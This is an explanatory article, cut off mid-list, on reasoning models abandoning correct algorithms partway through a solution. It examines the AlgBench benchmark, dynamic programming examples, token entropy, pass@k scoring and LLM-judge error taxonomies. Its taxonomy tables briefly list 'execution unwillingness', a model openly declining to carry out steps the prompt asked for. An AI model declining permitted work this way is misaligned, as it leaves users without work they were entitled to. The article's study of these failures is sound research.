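# Strategic Over-Shifts: Why Reasoning Models Abandon Correct Algorithms Partway Through

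## What is a strategic over-shift?

A strategic over-shift is a failure in which a reasoning model sets out a correct algorithm for a problem, then switches to another approach instead of carrying it out. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate reasoning before its answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, and readers can see over-shifts in it.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a short example in *AlgBench*, a set of more than 3,000 test problems about algorithms. The task is to select contestants who each have two scores, D and P. The model writes that it must track both totals and the number of contestants selected, and it proposes a four-index table, `dp[i][k][d][p]`, to hold that information. It writes a formula for computing each entry from earlier ones and sets some starting values. Then it writes "Wait, maybe there is a better solution"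 and returns to the question of how to model the problem.

For a case like this to count as an over-shift, three conditions have to hold:

1. The plan was correct. The plan is the stated algorithm, and it is correct if following it without mistakes would give the right answer.
2. Execution had begun or was due. Execution means carrying out the plan's steps on the actual input. A model that compares two methods before settling on either of them has not over-shifted.
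3. The model left the plan without a good reason.

The third condition is the hardest to establish, but even the first takes some care. In the contestant problem, the table suits the task, but the printed formula can't be evaluated as written because m and n appear on its right-hand side but not on its left. Whether the plan counts as correct may depend on whether the reader is willing to repair the indices.

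Sun and colleagues introduced the term in a paper that the Association for Computational Linguistics published in July 2026. In their list of error types, they label the behaviour "strategic over-exploration" (SOE), which they apply to a model that finds the right states for a dynamic programming solution (explained below) and then searches needlessly for something better. In the abstract, they also describe the behaviour as caused by highly predictable tokens, such as digits and brackets. The three conditions don't include a cause, so a trace can meet all of them whatever made the model switch.

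Few other researchers use the term. Most related work studies underthinking, the tendency to leave promising lines of thought before developing them far enough to reach an answer. Underthinking is broader because it does not require the model to have found a complete, correct algorithm.

### Dynamic programming and a worked example

Dynamic programming solves a problem by filling a table with answers to smaller subproblems, each computed from earlier entries. Erickson (2018), in *Dynamic Programming*, a chapter of his algorithms textbook, divides the work into two stages. The first, which he calls the hard part, is to write a recurrence, a formula that gives the answer to a problem in terms of the answers to smaller versions of it. The second, which he regards as relatively mechanical, is to start from the base cases, where the answer is obvious, and compute each entry after the entries it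 depends on. For a reasoning model, the first stage produces most of the plan and the second is largely execution, so a model that over-shifts on a dynamic programming problem abandons the algorithm after it has finished the harder stage.

Here is an invented example. The coins are worth 1, 3 and 4, there are plenty of each, and the task is to make 6 with as few coins as possible. Write f(n) for the fewest coins that make n. Whichever coin c goes down last, the others must make n − c, and they should do so as cheaply as possible. That gives the recurrence

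f(n) = 1 + min f(n − c),

where the minimum runs over the coins no larger than n, and f(0) = 0. Filling the table from the left gives:

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(n) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The last entry is 1 + min(f(5), f(3), f(2)) = 1 + min(2, 1, 2) = 2, and both coins are 3s. The table saves work because the same subproblem is used more than once. For instance, f(3), f(5) and f(6) all use f(2), but the solver computes it only once.

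Suppose a model writes this recurrence, fills in f(0) to f(3) correctly, and then writes "wait, maybe take the largest coin first". It takes a 4, adds two 1s to reach 6, and answers three coins. This is a strategic over-shift because the model abandoned a correct recurrence when three more entries would have produced the answer.

The method that replaced the table is a greedy algorithm, which takes whatever looks best at each step without using solutions to smaller subproblems. Erickson warns that many students try a greedy strategy first on problems that call for dynamic programming, and that it is very rarely correct. The mistake in the invented example is therefore familiar among people, but starting with a greedy method is a different error from starting with the right recurrence and then abandoning it.

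Two other kinds of failure can look the same from outside. In the first, the model keeps to a correct recurrence but makes an arithmetic slip. For example, it might add 1 and 0 at f(3) and get 2, then do everything else correctly and find f(6) = 1 + min(2, 2, 2) = 3. In the second, the model correctly executes a wrong plan. For example, it might start from f(n) = 1 + f(n − c), where c is always the largest coin that fits, which is the greedy method written as a recurrence. Its table agrees with the correct one up to f(5), but then it gets f(6) = 1 + f(2) = 3.

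All of these traces end in the same wrong answer, three coins. A grader that checks only final answers can't tell them apart, so a person or a machine has to read the traces to count over-shifts.

Researchers use indicator words such as "wait", "but" and "maybe" to find places where a model might have changed its strategy, but a person or program still has to judge whether it did. For example, a model may write "wait, let me check f(3)", confirm that f(3) is 1, and carry on to f(4) with the same strategy.

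### When is there a good reason to leave a plan?

The third condition looks easy to apply in the coin example because the table is tiny and the greedy method fails. With American coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25 cents, the greedy method of taking the largest coin first always gives the fewest coins, so a model that dropped its table for it would reach the right answer with less work. The model had a good reason to switch if it had grounds to think the method was safe for those coins, but not if it just tried the method and got lucky. It may be impossible to tell which happened from the trace.

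A model may also abandon a correct algorithm because it would take too long to write out. In an invented version of the contestant problem with ten contestants, up to four selections, and totals of up to 40 for each score, a full table has 10 × 4 × 40 × 40 = 64,000 entries. Sun and colleagues limited each response to about 32,000 tokens and told the models not to run code, so a model could not have written out a table of that size. But there are only 386 ways to choose four or fewer of the ten contestants, so listing only the totals that some selection can reach would be long but manageable. It seems hard to say in general whether a model that drops its plan because the table is too big is making a sound judgement or an excuse. That depends on the instance and on whether the model could have found the shorter way to carry out its plan.

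AlgBench prompts name the algorithm the model should use. If a prompt names dynamic programming, switching to a greedy method violates it, but switching to a different dynamic programming table does not. The contestant case may well be the second kind of switch, since the model's output includes a plan to rethink how to model the problem but nothing about giving up dynamic programming.

A single trace doesn't show what would have happened had the model stayed with its plan. The nearest thing to a formal treatment comes from research on the opposite phenomenon, changes of strategy that help. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for "Aha!" moments in more than a million traces from models in training on crossword clues, mathematics problems and sliding-block puzzles. They count a moment as genuine only if the model failed on the problem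 at every earlier stage of training, rarely changed strategy on it at those stages, and now succeeds more often in the traces that contain a change than in its traces overall. The definition applies to a problem at a given stage of training, and checking it takes many attempts at the same problem. A similar test for over-shifts would compare how often a model succeeds when it stays with a correct plan and when it leaves one.

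The results of d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro cover all changes of strategy, including changes away from bad plans, so they do not measure over-shifts. They do show why one should not assume in advance whether the third condition is met. About 6.3% of the traces contained a change of strategy, and those traces were usually less accurate than the rest. Yet when they queried a model a second time with an added sentence telling it to reconsider, its accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems rose by 8.41 percentage points in the cases where it had been most uncertain. Reconsidering can evidently help, so identifying an over-shift requires knowing that the abandoned plan was sound.

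### Traces, tokens and training

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a symbol. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one to add to the text. A plan in a reasoning trace is therefore text like any other. Once the model has written the coin recurrence, the recurrence influences the probabilities of everything that follows, and usually makes f(4) likely to follow f(3). But no separate mechanism makes the model follow the plan, and at every position there is some chance, often tiny, of a token that leads away from it.

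Developers commonly turn a language model into a reasoning model through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the dominant approach. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical reward for each output it produces, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. In an older variant, a second model trained to predict human preferences provides the rewards. With verifiable rewards, an automatic check provides them instead. In the version *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes, the model writes its reasoning between two markers and puts its final answer in a box. A program extracts the boxed answer, compares it with the known solution, and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they do not.

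The check typically covers only the answer and perhaps the format. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) presents this as an advantage, since a model whose reasoning is not graded is free to discover reasoning that works. However, the reward also does not depend on whether the model kept to its plan. In the coin problem, the model that over-shifts and the model that adds 1 and 0 wrongly both receive 0. With American coins, a model that abandons a correct table for a lucky guess receives the same 1 as one that completes it.

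These models attracted interest partly because they can change course. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with rule-based rewards of this kind and without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the model began during training to pause and re-evaluate its reasoning, using phrases like "Wait, let me reconsider", although nobody had told it to. DeepSeek's researchers called this an "aha moment", and the survey lists it among the sophisticated behaviours that emerged, but an over-shift can begin with the same phrases.

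### Token entropy

Since Sun and colleagues explain over-shifts through predictable tokens, the discussion needs a measure of predictability. Token entropy is that measure. If the model gives the possible next tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy at that position is

H = −Σ p log p,

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one token is certain, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.

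Suppose the model has just written "f(6) = 1 + 1 =" and gives the digit 2 a probability of 0.98, with 0.01 for each of two other tokens. The likely token contributes −0.98 × log 0.98, or about 0.02, and each of the others contributes −0.01 × log 0.01, or about 0.046, so the entropy is about 0.11 nats. Suppose instead that the model has finished a sentence and is equally likely to begin the next one with "So", "Now", "Next" or "Wait". Each has a probability of 0.25, so the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39 nats.

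In real traces, entropy is unevenly distributed across tokens. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of over a million tokens that the reasoning model Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. Roughly half had an entropy below 0.01, meaning the model put roughly 99.9% of the probability on a single token, so the 0.11 in the first example is not especially low. Only a fifth exceeded 0.672, which is close to the 0.69 of an even choice between two tokens.

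Wang and colleagues found that, among frequent tokens, those with the highest average entropy were often connecting words, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which set the direction of what comes next. Those with the lowest were often word endings, code fragments and parts of mathematical expressions. In the coin trace, the brackets and most of the table's digits probably have low entropy, while the "wait" before the greedy method probably has relatively high entropy.

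Strictly speaking, entropy is a property of a position in the text, not of the token that ends up there, because it depends on all the probabilities the model assigned at that point. The same token can therefore appear at both low-entropy and high-entropy positions. The digit 2 is almost certain after "1 + 1 =". After "the fewest coins that make 6 is", the model might give 2 and 3 nearly equal chances if the trace contains no working yet.

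## How was it found, and how common is it?

Sun and colleagues came across over-shifts while using AlgBench, a benchmark they built to test whether reasoning models understand algorithms or just solve many problems that happen to involve them. The models did badly on dynamic programming, so the researchers labelled the errors in the wrong answers, and they noticed over-shifts when they looked at those answers more closely. The evidence on how often over-shifts happen therefore depends on the benchmark's problems, how the models answered them and how the team labelled the errors.

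### The problems

Earlier tests of algorithmic reasoning often take problems from programming sites such as Codeforces and LeetCode. Sun and colleagues object that these problems may need several algorithms, so you can't tell from a failure which one the model got wrong. Models may also have seen the problems in training. For AlgBench, experienced competitive programmers wrote original problems that each require one algorithm, and the team checked that none of them appeared on open platforms. The paper's counts add up to 3,120 problems on 27 algorithms.

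The algorithms fall into six categories:

- Non-optimised algorithms follow a direct procedure, such as exhaustive search.
- Euclidean-structured algorithms work on data in a fixed order, such as a list of numbers.
- Non-Euclidean-structured algorithms work on networks of connected points.
- Locally optimised algorithms include greedy methods and ways of finding the shortest routes from a single point.
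- Globally optimised algorithms combine the answers to subproblems. This is the largest category, with 960 problems, and 720 of them are on five kinds of dynamic programming.
- Heuristic-optimised algorithms use an estimate of the remaining cost to guide a search.

Sun and colleagues print only one full prompt, in which eight students of different heights line up for a photograph in rows of six, one and one. Heights must decrease from left to right in each row and from back to front in each column. The model must count the possible arrangements using linear dynamic programming, which fills its table along a sequence.

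Counting arrangements like these is a classic exercise (mathematicians call them standard Young tableaux), so "original" may mean new wording and numbers more than new ideas. The prompt also puts the row of six at the front, though its writer probably meant the back. As written, if the rows line up on the left, only one arrangement works, because the student at the back must be taller than the one in the middle, who must be taller than everyone in front. With the row of six at the back there would be 21, because the tallest student takes the back left corner and any two of the other seven can stand in front. The paper doesn't give the expected answer, but if it is 21, a model that read the prompt literally would be marked wrong, and its sound reasoning would be included in the analysis of errors. We can't tell from one prompt how many others have a similar fault.

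### How the models answered

The team tested 25 models released between December 2023 and December 2025. Seven of them, including Llama 3 and Mixtral, are conventional chat models without training in long reasoning, though the team calls all 25 reasoning models. The seven chat models scored between 1% and 13% on globally optimised algorithms, and the other 18 scored between 25% and 49%.

All these scores are pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts gives the right answer. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is

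1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that is right in 10% of its attempts at a problem has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. Sun and colleagues don't state k, the number of attempts, so nobody can convert their scores into success rates for a single attempt. If k were 8, a score of 49% could mean that the model was right in about 8% of its attempts, if every problem was equally hard for it, or in 49%, if it always solved some problems and never solved the rest.

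A pass@k score can hide many failed attempts, since a model could over-shift in seven attempts out of eight and still get full credit for the problem. A related benchmark, *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), collected eight responses per problem from most models and four from a few others. AlgBench may have used similar numbers of responses, since two of its researchers also worked on that study. On one group of the related benchmark's tasks, with networks of 81 to 120 points, Qwen3-32B found the right answer at least once for 92% of problems, but its most common answer was right for only 51%.

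Sun and colleagues write that the models chose tokens by greedy decoding with a temperature of 0.6, which is contradictory. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so repeated attempts would normally be identical and there would be little point in making k of them. A temperature of 0.6 only makes sense with random sampling. It raises each probability to the power 1/0.6 and rescales the results, which turns a 60–40 choice between two tokens into roughly 66–34.

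They probably sampled. Qwen's *Quickstart*, a guide to Alibaba's Qwen3 models, recommends a temperature of 0.6 for reasoning and warns that greedy decoding can cause worse performance and endless repetition. A model using greedy decoding would write "wait" only where that was its most probable next token, whereas with sampling some changes of strategy would be due to chance, and the same model might keep to its plan on the next attempt.

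### What the scores show

The abstract's headline figures, 92% on non-optimised algorithms and 49% on globally optimised ones, are both for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The table compares it with the largest and smallest Qwen3 models in the study. The dates are the release dates Sun and colleagues list.

| Category | Problems | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (Dec 2025) | Qwen3-235B (Jul 2025) | Qwen3-4B (Apr 2025) |
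|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-optimised | 300 | 92% | 78% | 70% |
| Euclidean-structured | 300 | 88% | 74% | 64% |
| Non-Euclidean-structured | 840 | 70% | 60% | 26% |
| Locally optimised | 480 | 69% | 57% | 31% |
| Globally optimised | 960 | 49% | 39% | 25% |
| Heuristic-optimised | 240 | 49% | 41% | 31% |

Other leading models of the time also scored below 50% on globally optimised algorithms. Grok 4 (July 2025) got 48%, o3 (April 2025) 45%, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) 43% and Claude Opus (November 2025) 32%.

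These models do fairly well at some kinds of dynamic programming. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 63% on linear dynamic programming and 65% on interval dynamic programming, where each table entry covers a stretch of a sequence. Both scores are higher than its 51% on greedy problems, which are supposedly easier. The gap is wider for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 73% on linear dynamic programming and 54% on greedy problems. The category averages hide large differences between algorithms, and a theory of why models fail at dynamic programming in general would have to account for these higher scores.

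The paper also includes normalised scores, calculated by subtracting the average of all the models from each model's score on a task and dividing by the spread. These help compare models, but they can't show that one category is harder than another, because subtracting the average removes that difference. The finding that globally optimised algorithms are hard therefore depends on the raw scores.

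No AlgBench scores for newer models seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The newest model in the study is a year old, and models have improved a great deal since, so the scores show what models could do in 2025. *AlgoBench* (2026) is a separate project with a similar name. It generates new problems automatically and tests how well models adapt algorithms when they write code, so its results can't replace the missing AlgBench scores.

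### Do larger models do better?

Sun and colleagues compared five sizes of Qwen3, from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In their full results, the score rose from 31% to 57% on locally optimised algorithms, a gain of just over 80%, and from 26% to 60% on non-Euclidean-structured ones, a gain of about 130%. They appear to have swapped the two gains when they write that the score rose by more than 120% on locally optimised algorithms and more than 80% on non-Euclidean-structured ones.

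They also call the improvement on globally optimised algorithms marginal. The score rose from 25% to 39%, a gain of 14 percentage points, or 56% in relative terms. That is well below the gains in the two categories that improved most, but it isn't negligible. The average again hides large differences between algorithms. On linear dynamic programming the score rose from 22% to 59%, while on tree dynamic programming, where the subproblems are the branches of a tree, the smallest and largest models both scored 22%.

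The largest model may differ from the others in training as well as size. Qwen released the whole series on 29 April 2025, then released updated versions of the 235B model on 21 and 25 July. The AlgBench paper dates its 235B model to July and the four smaller ones to April. If the team used an updated version, some of the gain could come from newer training. Among the four April models, the score on globally optimised algorithms rose from 25% at 4B to 29% at 8B and 34% at 14B, then fell to 32% at 32B.

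### The tree dynamic programming anomaly

Qwen3-8B scored highest of all 25 models on tree dynamic programming. This is odd because it is a small model that trails the leading ones by a wide margin almost everywhere else.

| Model | Release date | Linear dynamic programming | Tree dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Dec 2025 | 63% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 73% | 18% |
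| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 47% | 17% |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 59% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | Jul 2025 | 59% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | Apr 2025 | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen3-14B | Apr 2025 | 45% | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B | Apr 2025 | 37% | 30% |

Of the 120 tree problems, Qwen3-8B solved about 36 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale about 22. Luck could produce a gap of 14 problems between two models, but it is a less convincing explanation when the top four models in the table all score between 17% and 20% and the Qwen3 scores fall steadily from 8B to 235B. Even Qwen3-Coder-30B, one of the seven models without long reasoning, got 18%.

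Strong models may over-shift more on these problems, perhaps because they know more alternatives to try. Or they may write longer traces and reach the limit of about 32,000 tokens before they finish. Some of the problems may also be ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key, as the photograph problem may. Sun and colleagues don't discuss the anomaly, and they don't publish error labels for the leading models, which could show the cause.

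Faulty problems seem at least as likely an explanation as the other two, because something similar happens with a much easier technique. Difference arrays are a simple way to add a number to a whole stretch of a list. Seven models scored exactly 50% on the 60 problems about them, and Gemini 3 Pro and o3 scored 48%, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 93% and Grok 4 scored 96%. It would be strange for so many models to understand exactly half of an elementary technique. The wording or answer format of half the problems may have caused the errors. Until someone checks the problems, low scores on tree dynamic programming aren't good evidence that models abandon their plans.

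### How the errors got their labels

Sun and colleagues set up an automatic process to find out what went wrong in each failed attempt:

1. They kept only the responses with wrong final answers.
2. They split each response at its blank lines and numbered the pieces.
3. Qwen3-235B grouped the pieces into sections and summarised each one.
4. o3 gave each section one or more labels from a list of error types, which includes strategic over-exploration (SOE).
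5. They calculated how the labels were distributed in each category of algorithms.

The first step leaves out every over-shift that ended in a right answer, whether the model returned to its plan, found another sound method or guessed correctly. It may also leave out some of the worst cases, in which the model keeps looking for a better strategy until it runs out of tokens and never gives a final answer. The paper doesn't explain whether such a response counts as wrong.

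To apply the SOE label correctly in the fourth step, o3 has to recognise that the abandoned plan was correct, but it solved only 45% of the globally optimised problems itself, even with k attempts at each. Checking a plan may be easier than finding one, especially with the right answer at hand, but Sun and colleagues don't say whether o3 was given the answer. They also don't report any human check of the labels.

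Zhang and colleagues, who used almost the same process, did have people check their labels. Qwen2.5-72B grouped the pieces and o3-mini labelled the sections. Three postgraduates with competitive programming experience reviewed a subset of the labels and found them consistent with their own judgement. This gives some reassurance about the method, although the paper doesn't report the size of the subset or a rate of agreement. The check doesn't validate the SOE label, because the paper's list of errors doesn't include dropping a correct plan.

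Their results show how often models can fail without changing strategy. For Qwen3-32B, errors in carrying out an algorithm made up 35.3% of the labels on one group of graph tasks and 48.6% on another, while errors in choosing an algorithm made up less than 6% on both. The most common execution errors were updating intermediate results incorrectly and missing elements.

### How common are over-shifts?

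Sun and colleagues say strategic over-exploration has a "relatively significant prevalence" in globally optimised tasks. They chart the distribution of error types, but give no percentage for this one in the text.

Even an exact percentage for this behaviour would depend on what was being counted. For example, a model might make 100 attempts at dynamic programming problems and get half of them wrong. It states a correct plan in 60 attempts and over-shifts in 12 of those, of which 4 still reach the right answer. The model has then over-shifted in 20% of the attempts where it could have done so (12 of 60), and over-shifts appear in 16% of its wrong answers (8 of 50). If o3 attaches 120 error labels to those wrong answers and marks each over-shift once, SOE makes up less than 7% of the labels (8 of 120). A distribution of labels gives the last figure, but the first is the one that measures how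 likely a model is to abandon a correct plan.

SOE is concentrated in globally optimised tasks partly because of how the researchers defined it. The written definition refers specifically to dynamic programming, and AlgBench puts all its dynamic programming problems in the globally optimised category. If o3 followed the definition, it would rarely have used the label in other categories, even when a model dropped a correct greedy algorithm or a correct search.

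The published error charts and the analysis of predictable tokens also cover only Qwen3 models. The charts show Qwen3-8B in the main text and sizes from 4B to 235B in the appendix. Sun and colleagues nevertheless write that most reasoning models struggle with over-exploration. They may be right, but they publish no breakdown of errors for DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Claude or OpenAI's models. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, for example, failed on about half of the globally optimised problems, but the published data don't show how many of those failures, if any, were due to over-shifts.

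Zhang and colleagues come closer to counting changes of strategy directly. They cut traces at words such as "wait", "but" and "so", then had Qwen2.5-72B label each piece as self-checking, a change of strategy or something else. But they didn't check whether the strategy before the change was correct, so their count includes both over-shifts and sensible decisions to give up on a bad approach.

### The printed example

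Readers can examine only one over-shift themselves, the contestant problem with the four-index table. The model's formula leaves m and n unexplained, uses j for both a number of selected contestants and a particular contestant, and has no clear way to skip a contestant. One of the starting values also looks wrong. If the first index counts the contestants considered so far and the second counts those selected, the model sets the entry for one contestant considered and none selected to 0. That entry should be 1, like the entry for no contestants considered, because both totals are zero when nobody is selected.

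Sun and colleagues may have introduced some of these slips when they shortened the trace. But the plan as printed wouldn't work, and a model that noticed this would have had good reason to reconsider. The excerpt ends just after the model decides to rethink the problem. The paper doesn't identify the model or show what it tried next, so readers can't tell whether it went back to using the table.

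## How do error taxonomies classify it?

An error taxonomy is a list of named mistakes to look for in a trace. An LLM judge, a language model that labels or grades another model's output, often does the labelling. Strategic over-shifts are hard to fit into such a list because they combine a correct plan with a bad decision to leave it, and most labels describe a single mistake. AlgBench has a code meant for this behaviour. Two other taxonomies from 2026 have no such code, so an over-shift would be grouped with quite different mistakes.

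### AlgBench's four classes

Sun and colleagues define 45 kinds of error and sort them into four classes:

- Algorithm design errors (16 codes) occur when the model fails to find a sound method. "Incorrect algorithm" covers a method that doesn't suit the problem, and "Markov property violation" covers a dynamic programming table that leaves out information later entries need.
- Algorithm execution errors (25 codes) occur when the general approach is right but the model goes wrong in carrying it out. "Computation errors" are arithmetic slips, "index confusions" include counting from 0 instead of 1, and "state transition error" means applying the recurrence wrongly.
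- Instruction-inconsistent algorithm errors (4 codes) are departures from the method that the prompt named, even if the replacement works. They include "brute-force substitution" and "execution unwillingness".
- Information errors have a single code, "knowledge gap", for a model that doesn't understand a concept the problem depends on.

Strategic over-exploration (SOE) is one of the 25 execution codes. It applies only when the model has already found the correct states (the quantities that index the table), so most of the design work is done and execution is the natural class. Most of the other execution codes cover steps that the model did badly or left out, but SOE covers a decision to stop doing the steps and think about something else. A high total for execution errors could therefore come from a model that calculates badly or from one that calculates well but abandons the algorithm.

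The code is also less strict than the definition of a strategic over-shift, since it requires correct states but not a correct recurrence. The contestant trace meets the code but not the definition, because its states are correct but its recurrence is faulty.

### Telling similar codes apart

Six other codes cover behaviour that is easy to confuse with SOE. For each code, the table gives a question that distinguishes it and an invented answer to the coin problem (making 6 with as few coins as possible, using coins worth 1, 3 and 4). All the invented answers reach the same wrong result, three coins.

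| Code | Class | Distinguishing question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic over-exploration | Execution | Did the model have the right table and look for something better instead of filling it in? | Writes the recurrence, tries out several neater ideas and settles for 4 + 1 + 1 |
| Incorrect algorithm | Design | Did the model choose a method that can't be relied on for this problem? | Takes the largest coin first and never considers a table |
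| Brute-force substitution | Instruction | Did the model list possibilities when the prompt named a more efficient method? | Lists combinations of coins but misses 3 + 3 |
| Direct mathematical calculation | Design and instruction | Did the model use a formula in place of the algorithm? | Divides 6 by the average coin value and rounds up |
| Execution unwillingness | Instruction | Did the model openly decline to do the steps? | Writes that it won't fill in the table and estimates three |
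| Random guess | Instruction | Did the model give no reason for its answer or its change of method? | Answers three without any working |
| Incorrect termination | Execution | Did the model keep to the algorithm but stop at the wrong point? | Gets 1 + f(2) = 3 for the last entry and stops before trying the 3 coin |

These questions separate clear cases, but a real over-shift can fit several codes. The definition of "incorrect algorithm" gives the example of a greedy approach to a problem that needs dynamic programming. The model in the original coin trace ends up making that same mistake. The judge, o3, could give one response several labels, such as SOE for the second thoughts and incorrect algorithm for the greedy calculation. In the totals, these would look like two unrelated errors, and the second would suggest that the model never found a good plan.

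The "Random guess" code also covers a model that "switches to an unrelated method without justification", which is close to the definition of a strategic over-shift and isn't limited to dynamic programming. o3's choice between this code and SOE may have depended on how unrelated the new method seemed.

Whether an error counts as SOE or execution unwillingness can depend on what the model happens to write. Suppose two models both abandon a table because it is too long. One writes that it won't compute thousands of entries, and the other writes "maybe there is a shorter way". The first fits an instruction error and the second an execution error, even though the reason is the same.

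### Problems with the SOE code

Because SOE is restricted to dynamic programming, it is concentrated in globally optimised problems, and similar cases elsewhere are spread across other codes. If a model correctly started Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way of finding shortest routes, and dropped it halfway for guesswork, the closest codes would be "random guess" or "incorrect algorithm".

The boundary is unclear even within the globally optimised category. A quarter of its problems (240 of 960) involve shortest routes between all pairs of points or common ancestors in trees. Sun and colleagues don't list these among their kinds of dynamic programming, but they explain that the usual methods for both work the same way. We don't know whether o3 used SOE for them. Many other codes also apply to only one type of problem, such as "capacity constraint violation" for flows through a network, so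 differences between categories partly reflect which codes o3 could choose from.

More seriously, the definition of SOE doesn't match the discussion of it. In the definition, the model wastes computation searching for better strategies. In the main text, it abandons a correct procedure too early, and the conclusion adds that the alternatives are often wrong. Suppose a model sets up the coin table, writes two pages on whether a greedy method would be quicker, then returns to the table and makes an arithmetic slip at f(6). It has wasted computation but kept its plan, and o3 could still label those two pages as SOE. Another model might drop the table in one sentence and take the largest coin. It has abandoned a correct plan but wasted almost no computation, so o3 might label the error only as an incorrect algorithm.

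The SOE total may therefore include harmless detours and miss some of the abrupt switches that the paper is most concerned with.

"Direct mathematical calculation" appears in both the design class and the instruction class, with nearly the same definition. Yet an unsound method and a disobedient one are different failures. Take the photograph problem with the row of six at the back. A standard result, the hook length formula, gives the number of arrangements in one line:

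8! / (8 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 × 2 × 1) = 40,320 / 1,920 = 21.

A model that used it would ignore the instruction to use linear dynamic programming, but its method would be valid. The paper doesn't explain how the team classified such cases, so the totals for both classes are uncertain. A model that abandoned a half-filled table for a formula would be even harder to classify, because SOE would also fit.

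### GrAlgoBench

Zhang and colleagues used a much shorter list of errors with GrAlgoBench, the graph benchmark they presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026. It has nine tasks about networks of connected points. Three call for listing possibilities (enumeration), three for searching through the network (exploration) and three for greedy methods (intuition). The team extracted 2,700 networks from real ones, including street maps, airline routes and links between Wikipedia articles. The extracted networks come in six sizes, from 8 to 160 points.

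The standard prompts describe the task but don't name an algorithm, so the taxonomy needs no class for ignoring instructions. Its four classes contain seven codes:

- Algorithm selection errors are incorrect or suboptimal algorithms.
- Algorithm execution errors are wrongly updated intermediate results, missing elements and misjudged conditions.
- Information errors are mistakes in remembering the network, such as inventing or forgetting a link.
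- Output quality errors are redundancy, meaning needless repetition or superfluous material.

None of these classes describes leaving a correct plan. If the model switches to a method that doesn't work, the switch would probably count as an incorrect algorithm. If it moves between alternatives without settling on one, the judge might label that redundancy. If it never finishes the original procedure, the unprocessed points could count as missing elements. The decision to leave a correct plan could therefore fall into any of three classes, depending on what the model does next.

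The small share of selection errors for Qwen3-32B suggests that over-shifts to a wrong method were not a leading cause of its failures. But redundancy made up 37.7% of the labels on exploration tasks, slightly more than execution errors, and some of those redundancy labels could mark abandoned plans. The written definition of redundancy doesn't help identify them, because it covers low-quality output with a correct answer, while the team labelled only responses with wrong answers. The judge's prompt omits the condition that the answer be correct.

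The choice of tasks may also have reduced the number of over-shifts. Zhang and colleagues first tried a wider range of problems and kept the nine where it was relatively clear which algorithm the models were using. That makes sense for a benchmark organised by type of algorithm, but it could have removed the problems where models switch between algorithms most.

One of the printed traces contrasts with an over-shift because the model keeps the same algorithm throughout but executes it badly. Qwen3-32B has to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a group of Sydney streets. It uses Kruskal's algorithm, which repeatedly adds the lowest-weight remaining link unless that would close a loop. The model miscounts how many links have each of several weights, identifies some of the mistakes, restarts the calculation and makes more. The error labels include forgotten links,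 wrongly updated results and redundancy.

Memory seems to cause much of the difficulty. Mistakes in remembering the network made up more than 21% of Qwen3-32B's labels on exploration and intuition tasks. Most of the models, which date from 2025 or earlier, had an average accuracy below 50% on networks of more than 120 points. Qwen3-32B solved 87% of problems on networks of 31 to 50 points but only 47% on the largest networks, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right.

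Larger networks need more steps as well as more memory, so Zhang and colleagues also kept the networks the same and made the names of the points longer. On the task of finding the heaviest triangle of connected points, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 100% with descriptions of about 4,000 tokens to 22% with 64,000, although the algorithm had not changed. Long inputs alone can therefore lower accuracy, so a drop on long problems is weak evidence that a model has abandoned its plan.

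The benchmark also helps explain overthinking, in which a model spends more reasoning than a problem needs. The models rarely wrote much more after reaching a correct answer. In responses that contained one, on average at least 88% of the text came before or with its first appearance. Much of the excess came from checking along the way, and in most cases fewer than 30% of the checks found an earlier error.

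That figure may make checking look more wasteful than it is. The paper counts a check as effective only when it correctly identifies an error, so confirming that f(3) is 1 would be ineffective even though it could be sensible. The judge's prompt is looser and counts a check as effective if it properly evaluates the earlier text. Under the same prompt, a change of strategy is effective if it "effectively alter[s] or adjust[s]" the earlier strategy. This applies whether or not the earlier strategy was correct, so a clean switch from the coin table to the greedy method could count as effective.

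### AlphaDiana

A taxonomy from October 2026 seems at first to have the missing label. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDiana*, studied agents, which combine a reasoning model with a harness, the software that runs its tools, manages its memory and decides when to call it again. They tested three models with three harnesses, and also had each model answer directly without tools. GPT-5.6-sol then labelled 2,857 wrong attempts with 17 codes in five families:

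- specification and state design
- reasoning and control
- tool and evidence interaction
- verification and finalisation
- resource and operational reliability.

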